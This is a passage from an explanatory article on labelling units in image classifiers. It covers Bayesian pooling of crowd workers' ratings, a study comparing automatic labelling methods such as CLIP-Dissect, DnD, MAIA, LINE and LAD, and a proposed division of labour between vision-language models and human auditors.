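odds afterwards = odds before × ((1 − e)/e)^(y − n)

With 23% errors, each yes multiplies the odds by about 3.35 and each no divides them by the same amount. The researchers tried two kinds of prior. One was the same for every image, at 5%, and the other came from SigLIP's estimate for that image. These are the results for three workers, using 60% as an example of an image that SigLIP thinks probably shows the concept:

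| "Yes" answers out of three | Majority vote | Starting from 5% | Starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absent | 0.1% | 4% |
| 1 | Absent | 2% | 31% |
| 2 | Present | 15% | 83% |
| 3 | Present | 66% | 98% |

The researchers use these probabilities directly in the correlation, so a doubtful image counts for less than a clear one. They estimate that pooling ratings this way reduces the number needed by a factor of about three. The benefit was smaller without importance sampling. In a simulation using random samples, a majority vote needed 40 times as many ratings as Bayesian pooling and importance sampling together, and Bayesian pooling alone needed 25 times as many. In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues also describe statistical models of annotators as better than majority voting at finding the correct label for language data.

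#### When workers make the same mistake

The formula multiplies the odds once per worker, which is valid only if the workers' mistakes are independent. Suppose the label is "crane", the unit responds to the bird, and the 10,000 images include 100 of the birds and 200 building sites with tower cranes. If every worker takes the label to include the machine as well as the bird, they will all say yes to the building sites. An image with three yeses would then show the bird only 23% of the time instead of 75%, even if workers made independent errors at the lower rate of 13% on everything else. Even with a hundred workers per image, two-thirds of the images with a majority of yeses would show building sites.

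*Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting* (Mao, Procaccia and Chen, 2013) reports extensive experiments on Mechanical Turk showing that people's noisy votes can differ from what popular theoretical models predict.

*Beyond Top Activations* includes a version of the pooling method in which every combination of image and label has its own error rate. The distribution of error rates that best fitted the workers' answers had an average of 23%, but it implies that a worker was more likely to be wrong than right on about one combination in eight. In those cases, adding workers makes a majority vote more likely to be wrong. This version is more realistic than the simple one but was slightly less accurate, possibly because nine answers are too few to estimate a separate error rate for each image.

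### What the crowd study found

In the main study, workers saw a label with 15 images at a time and selected the images that showed the concept. The researchers tested 100 units from each of two networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50, which is convolutional, and ViT-B-16, which uses a newer design called a transformer. Five automatic methods each labelled every unit, giving 1,000 pairs of unit and label.

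The estimated savings shrank before publication:

| | Early draft, 2025 | Published version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' error rate | 13% | 23% |
| Saving from importance sampling | About 30 times | About 13 times |
| Saving from Bayesian pooling | About 5 times | About 3 times |
| Ratings per label | 90 images, 2 workers each | 180 images, 3 workers each |
| Cost of checking 1,000 labels | $720 instead of $108,000 | $2,160 instead of $90,000 |

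*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a workshop poster about the same project, estimates the cost differently, at $800 instead of $45,000. The larger amounts are estimates of what random sampling and majority voting would have cost for the same accuracy, so they depend on the assumed error rate. At the published price of $2.16 per label, a laboratory can still afford to check hundreds of labels.

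These are the average correlations from the published study, with Bayesian pooling from each kind of prior:

| Labelling method | ResNet-50, same prior for all images | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, same prior for all images | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
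| DnD | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations did best in every column, but its scores were still low. A correlation of 0.245 means the label accounts for only about 6% of the variation in a unit's activation.

The researchers think Linear Explanations did best because it was the only one of the five methods designed to fit a unit's whole range of activations. MAIA and DnD use language models and can produce detailed descriptions, but they focus on the strongest responses, which often makes their labels too specific. The people who wrote the MILANNOTATIONS descriptions also saw only top-activating images, so their labels may well have the same problem. The crowd study didn't include any labels written by people.

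Some of the low scores are due to polysemantic units, such as one in ResNet-50 that responded to both trains and invertebrates. In an automatic evaluation, the ResNet-50 score for Linear Explanations rose from 0.24 to 0.38 when it could combine several concepts, almost five on average. By contrast, several ViT-B-16 units had labels with correlations above 0.5, including one that seemed to respond only to Alpine ibex and mountain goats.

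### How much of the check is human

The study used SigLIP at almost every stage. SigLIP helped choose the five methods to test, select the images workers saw and, for half of the columns in the table, weigh the workers' answers. Linear Explanations also used SigLIP to choose its labels. If SigLIP wrongly scores an image as showing a concept, the same mistake could affect both the label and its evaluation.

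Compared with using the same prior for every image, SigLIP's prior more than doubled the score for Linear Explanations on ViT-B-16 but raised DnD's by less than a third. Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect was statistically significant on both networks with SigLIP's prior, but on neither with the same prior for every image. Linear Explanations significantly beat the other three methods with either prior, so its success wasn't only due to SigLIP.

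The researchers got similar results when they repeated the analysis with a prior from SigLIP 2, but a newer model of the same family may share its predecessor's mistakes. A separate test is more reassuring because it used neither workers nor SigLIP's prior. The researchers used each method's labels to find ResNet-50 units that might recognise categories from other datasets, then measured how well those units recognised them. Labels from Linear Explanations led to the best units on two datasets and practically tied with those from CLIP-Dissect on the third.

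Whether to add SigLIP's prior to human ratings depends partly on the budget. In the validation test, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per label without its prior, or 100 with it. *Beyond Top Activations* recommends automatic evaluation below 100 ratings, a combination between 100 and 1,000, and human ratings alone above that. The main study used 540 ratings per label, which is in the middle range. However, the validation test used familiar ImageNet categories chosen to be fairly unambiguous, and SigLIP probably recognises these better than a concept such as "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". A study of unusual labels may therefore need human ratings even when SigLIP seems cheaper.

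Crowd workers have their own bias towards simple labels because they can't reliably confirm specialised ones. Suppose a unit responds only to Alpine ibex, and 10,000 images include 100 ibex and 200 other goats. If workers recognise every goat but can only guess which ones are ibex, they will say yes to "Alpine ibex" for about half of the ibex and half of the other goats. The correct label will then get a correlation of about 0.40, and the broader label "goat" will get 0.57. The study's instructions suggested an image search for unfamiliar words, but a worker who spends about 15 seconds on 15 pictures is unlikely to learn to tell similar animals apart.

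Better raters could reduce both problems. In the validation test, the crowd workers' agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was only 0.40, while three of the researchers reached 0.77 on a sample for the same 10 units. In the main study, the workers' agreement was lower, at 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B-16, partly because some labels, such as MAIA's "Undetermined Selectivity" for one unit, were impossible to judge. If careful raters made independent mistakes only 5% of the time, three yes votes for a concept that appears in 1% of images would be right 99% of the time, compared with 27% for the crowd workers.

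## Deciding what to hand over to a vision-language model

A *vision-language model* is a program that has learned from pictures paired with text. Some score how well a phrase fits a picture, and others write about the picture. Researchers now use them for tasks that people used to do: describing units, merging descriptions and checking labels.

Many studies judge a vision-language model by how closely its labels match human ones, so the annotators' mistakes carry over into the scores. Players of Deep Reveal wrote "steeple" for a map that highlighted mostly sky, and a model scored against their labels would be marked wrong for writing "sky". Comparing the model's labels with the classifier's behaviour avoids this problem, but usually requires another model to supply the test images or judge what they show.

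### From captions to experiments, 2022–2024

MILAN, the system introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaces the annotator who describes a unit. It learned from the MILANNOTATIONS descriptions. For a unit's highlighted regions E, it looks for the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe these regions as d, p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for a unit, whatever its regions, and λ is 0.2. Suppose people would write "animals" for these regions 10% of the time and "animal legs" 8% of the time, but use "animals" for 5% of all units and "animal legs" for only 0.1%. "Animals" then scores −1.70 and "animal legs" scores −1.14, so MILAN chooses "animal legs", whereas without the second term it would choose the vaguer "animals".

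Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's descriptions with human ones for four networks it hadn't learned from. MILAN's BERTScores were 0.31 to 0.38, and Network Dissection's were 0.21 to 0.25. The annotators scored 0.17 to 0.27 against one another on the same networks. If the scores are comparable, MILAN agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other, perhaps because it had learned their most typical wording. It also made mistakes an annotator probably wouldn't, such as calling brass instruments "noodle dishes".

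Another experiment used the descriptions to choose which units to delete from a network. The researchers trained a classifier on pictures, half of which had the correct category's name written in a corner, then tested it on pictures with random names. They used MILAN's descriptions to find 300 units that seemed to respond to text. Deleting 13 of them raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, while a similar procedure that ignored the descriptions raised it by less than one point. The 4.9-point figure is slightly inflated because the researchers used pictures with misleading names to decide when to stop deleting. Without those pictures, the gain was 3.1 points.

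*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaces the people who outlined concepts for Network Dissection with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. CLIP scores every image against each of 20,000 common English words. The method then records a unit's average activation on each image and gives the unit the word whose scores across the images best match those activations. Labeling all the units in five layers of ResNet-50 took four minutes.

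Oikarinen and Weng tested their method on a classifier's last layer, where the right label for each unit is the category's name. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its labels scored 0.53, compared with 0.30 for Network Dissection and 0.28 for MILAN. Replacing the method's list of 20,000 words with ImageNet's own category names raised the score to 0.97, so much of the error came from the word list. The method also averages over each activation map, which discards information about where the unit responded. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that its labels are sometimes too broad.

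*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* explains how Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) automates both describing the images and reconciling the descriptions. One model writes a caption for each top-activating image or crop, and GPT-3.5 turns the captions into five candidate labels. An image generator then makes ten pictures of each candidate, and DnD favours the label whose pictures activate the unit most. GPT-3.5 works only from the captions, so it can't recover a detail that all of them left out.

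People chose DnD's description as the best one more than twice as often as any competing method's. But in the later crowd study of correlations, which included images that don't activate a unit, DnD scored below CLIP-Dissect on both networks. People can evidently prefer a detailed description even when it doesn't predict a unit's responses any better.

MAIA (2024) also takes over the checking. It is an *agent*, a model that runs programs, examines the results and decides what to try next. *AnyBottle* (2026) includes a version of MAIA's instructions. Under these, the agent can retrieve top-activating images, generate or edit pictures, and measure the unit's response to them. It should run small experiments, revise its hypotheses, and reach a conclusion after 25 rounds. For the unit that responds only to convertibles, such an agent could generate a picture of a car with its roof open, edit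 the picture to close the roof, and see the activation disappear.

The agent can run this test but won't necessarily try it, and MAIA did poorly in the crowd study. Its original code used a preview version of GPT-4, so a newer model may do better. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor that works with newer models and can reuse results from earlier experiments.

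### LINE, which revises its labels

DnD proposes its candidates once. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, let a language model learn from the scores of its earlier guesses:

1. LINE measures a unit's response to 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. It starts a list with the five best category names and five random ones.
2. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the list with its scores and proposes a new concept.
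3. An image generator draws five pictures of it.
4. The unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score, and the concept joins the list.
5. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a broader concept based on the three best. The highest score on the whole list wins.

For one unit, the starting labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and LINE produced "weightlifting", which scored higher than the broader proposal "table-based exercise". On average, the winning label came from the language model for 25% of units and from the starting list of category names for the rest.

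The score works well for detecting labels that are too broad. Most generated pictures of a "car" would have a roof, so the convertible unit would give "car" a low average. But "red convertible" would score as high as "convertible", so the score doesn't detect labels that are too narrow. It also doesn't show when a unit responds to something else as well. Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that LINE may follow only one of a unit's meanings, although its list of scored concepts can help researchers spot the others.

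They tested LINE against the network's behaviour in two ways, using 100 units from each of six networks. The CoSy benchmark checks whether a unit responds more strongly to generated pictures of its label than to other images, with 1 as a perfect score. The other test is the correlation between a unit's activation and how well SigLIP thinks the label fits each image. Averaging the published results by type of network gives:

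| Test | LINE | DnD | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSy, four convolutional networks | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| CoSy, two transformers | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Correlation, four convolutional networks | 0.056 | 0.058 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| Correlation, two transformers | 0.029 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.024 |

LINE has a large lead on CoSy, but it uses the same image generator as the benchmark. With a different generator, LINE's CoSy scores fell but stayed above the other methods'. CoSy's measure also fails some of the sanity checks described earlier.

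The correlations use no generated images, and they are much less favourable. LINE has the best overall average, but a bug in DnD's program affected its results for transformers. The two methods score almost the same on the convolutional networks, and DnD did better on both of those trained on scenes. All the correlations are tiny, and even a correlation of 0.058 means that the label accounts for only about 0.3% of the variation in a unit's activation. SigLIP's scores probably vary for many reasons unrelated to the label, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the size of the correlations.

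The researchers also edited photographs to remove the labelled object. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the unit with that label almost to zero. In other cases the edit left the object in place or damaged the picture, so a failed test didn't always mean a wrong label.

### Naming concepts before finding them

LINE labels one unit at a time and doesn't measure whether the unit affects the prediction. Language-Anchored Decomposition, or LAD, explains a whole category. Like CRAFT, it approximates a table of activations by multiplying two smaller tables, but Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, fill in one of the two in advance:

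A ≈ S Wᵀ

Each row of A holds the activations at one position in one image. To make S, LAD first has a language model generate 25 short phrases for the category, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat. Software then draws a small red circle at each position, and CLIP scores how well every phrase fits the marked image. With S fixed, LAD calculates only W, which describes each phrase as a pattern of activity across the units, so every concept has a name from the start.

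The tests compare the concepts with the network's behaviour. *Insertion* measures how well the most important concepts restore the network's prediction, and *deletion* measures how much removing them damages it. Higher is better for both. These are results for 500 ImageNet categories, with FACE, a 2025 method that fits unnamed concepts to the classifier's outputs:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
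|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| LAD with S learned instead of fixed | 0.942 | 0.507 |

The last row shows that removing the top concepts did far less damage without CLIP's maps, so the maps helped LAD find patterns that the classifier uses.

However, these tests don't show that the patterns have the right names. Swapping the names "whiskers" and "pointy ears" after the calculation would leave every score the same. The "whiskers" pattern could also represent the fur between the whiskers, since the two occupy nearly the same positions, and deleting the pattern would still damage the prediction.

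A useful control would be to repeat the calculation with unrelated words. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, for classifiers that score named concepts and choose a category from the scores. In one earlier design, classifiers using random words were almost as accurate as the original network. In their own design, real concepts did better than random words when about three to five concepts explained each decision, but the advantage largely disappeared with ten or more. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that the names are right.

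LAD's results also varied by subject. On retina photographs it had the best deletion score, 0.954, against 0.863 for FACE. On skin lesions it again beat the other methods, but scored only 0.418. Its concepts there mostly marked the lesion's edge and the surrounding skin instead of the interior, which dermatologists consider most important. On a vision transformer the maps were diffuse, and the map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head. The deletion score was 0.02, but Akash and colleagues explain that it isn't comparable with the others because the transformer's prediction also uses information that the test doesn't change.

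### Naming regions without training

Fernández-Gutiérrez, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *Low-cost concept-based localized explanations*, tested the step in which an annotator looks at a region and names it. They gave four open models an image with a red box and asked for one word. For two of the datasets the models chose from a list. ADE20K has too many names for that, so the models answered freely and software matched each answer to the nearest of about 3,000 names. These are the shares of exact matches with the human labels, from the worst model to the best:

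| Dataset | Choices | Objects | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-Part | 20 objects or 89 parts | 62.2–88.6% | 15.5–51.1% |
| LIP (pictures of people) | 1 object or 19 parts | 81.8–99.9% | 14.4–48.1% |
| ADE20K | About 3,000 names | 4.0–26.6% | 6.1–43.7% |

The study's main figure of 62–88% comes from choosing among 20 kinds of object. Explanations of a classifier often need to name parts of objects, and even the best model got parts right only about half the time. The scores for people are less impressive than they look, because "person" was the only object on the list. The ADE20K scores are probably too low, because a reasonable synonym counts as wrong if it has its own entry.

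The boxes in this study came from human outlines of complete objects and parts, which are easier to name than a blurred patch on a saliency map. The study did not involve a classifier, so an exact match shows only that a model chose the annotator's word, not that any network used the concept. The largest model had only 32 billion parameters, and stronger models may well do better. Enlarging the crops to 512 by 512 pixels raised the best model's accuracy on parts from 44.2% to 51.0%.

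### What becomes easier

The clearest gain from using a vision-language model is the lower price. De Santis, who also worked on Deep Reveal, now uses GPT-4.1 to name units. The model receives ten images that activate a unit, with the important regions highlighted, and ten that don't. Five of the non-activating images are as similar as possible to the activating ones, so the model has to find a finer difference. De Santis and colleagues report that each name costs $0.02 and takes 10 to 20 seconds. At that price, naming all 20,272 units in MILANNOTATIONS would cost about $405, compared with roughly $4,800 for three human descriptions of each.

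Models can also examine many more images. The MILANNOTATIONS workers saw 15 per unit, while CLIP-Dissect can use all 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. GPT-4.1 marked whether each concept was present in up to 1,000 images, at $0.14 per concept. At the correlation study's price, paying one crowd worker to rate 1,000 images would cost about $4. The researchers showed GPT-4.1 the images in batches of 25 to save money, which made its answers slightly less accurate.

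Handing the naming to a vision-language model makes vocabulary more consistent, especially if the model chooses from a fixed list. It then won't call the same thing a "cross" in one place and a "crucifix" in another unless both words are on the list. Models that write freely still produce duplicates, and De Santis and colleagues had to merge names whose embeddings were nearly identical.

### What stays difficult

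A vision-language model that receives the same highlighted region as an annotator will miss the same unhighlighted concept. If the map leaves an ambulance's stripe dark, neither is likely to mention it. Methods that start with a list of words can avoid this only if the list includes the concept. A language model prompted for the visual features of an ambulance will probably list a stripe, but a prompt about X-rays is unlikely to produce a hospital tag that happens to appear in one set of them.

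Automatic filters can remove concepts as well. *ConEx* also starts from a language model's suggestions, then keeps those that another model can find in enough of the category's images and that cover the object well. This filter suits concepts such as a bird's beak, but it can remove background concepts such as the sea around a shark, which a developer may most need to know about.

Context misleads models as it does people. MILAN described a unit as "athletes" although the highlighted regions showed the crowd watching them. The highlighting itself can also cause errors. In the work with GPT-4.1, some concepts for moles referred to skin tone, probably because the highlighting had slightly changed the look of the surrounding skin and the model treated the change as a real feature.

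Repeatability can hide such errors. If six annotators write "grass" and four write "soccer field", researchers can see that the label is uncertain. Fernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues turned off random variation in their models, so a model that outputs "soccer field" once will do so every time. That consistency is not evidence that the label is right. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes, but many of these methods rely on CLIP or similar models.

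Models also rarely answer "unknown" when they can't identify a part. The researchers added "unknown" to the list of permitted names, but one model, Gemma 3, used it for only 0.35% of the parts in PASCAL-Part, although it named just 37.7% of them correctly.

### A division of labour

These results suggest giving models the repetitive work and people the cases where a wrong label is likely or costly:

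| Task | Who should do it | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting labels for everyday objects and scenes | Model | Images that don't activate the unit |
| Merging labels | Model, with the images | A person checks the largest groups |
| Marking a concept in thousands of images | Model | People rate a random sample |
| Naming specialist features | Model drafts, expert decides | Experts can reject every suggestion |
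| Naming unfamiliar features | Several people, separately | "I don't know" is an allowed answer |
| Testing whether the network uses a concept | Software that edits images or activations | Control edits |
| Auditing the finished labels | People | They write their own label first |

#### Specialist domains

The case for using experts is strongest in fields that a model's general knowledge doesn't cover. Zaigrajew and colleagues say that LINE may work poorly on medical and satellite images, because its language model and image generator must both have learned the concept. Language models also suggest features that an image can't show. De Santis and colleagues found descriptions of skin lesions such as "warm to the touch" in the automatically generated lists that earlier methods used.

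Experts are expensive, though, and they don't always agree, as the pathologists' labels for synthetic tissue images showed. Models can also find much of what a specialist would look for. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that automatic naming identified concepts such as pacemakers and fluid around the lungs in a model for chest X-rays, but also notes practical and methodological difficulties. Letting a model suggest several names and having an expert choose one or reject them all seems sensible. The expert still needs to see the images, because the model can attach a plausible medical term to the wrong region.

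#### Unfamiliar features

People are useful for features without an obvious name because they can describe a shape at length, disagree with one another or give up, and each of these responses is informative. A model that always picks the nearest word hides the difficulty of naming the feature. A starting list can also get in the way. LINE failed to find "graduation attire" for one unit, which Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute partly to starting from unrelated ImageNet categories.

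But people also tend to use familiar words, and they can't try hundreds of edited pictures, which an agent can do easily. A good compromise would be for the agent to make pairs of edited pictures and for people to compare them.

Software can also help decide which units people should examine. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, average CLIP's embeddings of a unit's example images and compare the result with two human-written lists, one of concepts the network should use and one of concepts it shouldn't. For a melanoma classifier, the first list can follow the ABCDE rule that doctors use, which covers features such as asymmetry and an irregular border. People should then examine the units that match neither list. The method can still miss a unit that CLIP wrongly matches to an acceptable concept.

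#### Audits of a sample

Auditors can't check every label by hand when a network has tens of thousands of units, but they can estimate the error rate from a random sample. If they find 10 wrong labels in a sample of 100, the true rate is probably between about 5% and 18%. If they find none, the rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean about 600 wrong labels in a network of 20,000 units. At the crowd study's price of $2.16 per label, checking 100 labels would cost $216, though it would be worth paying more for careful raters.

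A random sample is unlikely to include rare but serious errors, so researchers should also check the labels for units that strongly affect predictions and units on which models disagree. They should report these results separately so that they don't distort the estimate from the random sample.

The main argument against human audits is that people may simply approve what the model wrote. An auditor who sees the label "steeple" beside a patch of sky may look for a steeple and find a corner of one. Asking auditors for their own description before showing them the model's label reduces this risk. The audit should also include images that don't activate the unit.
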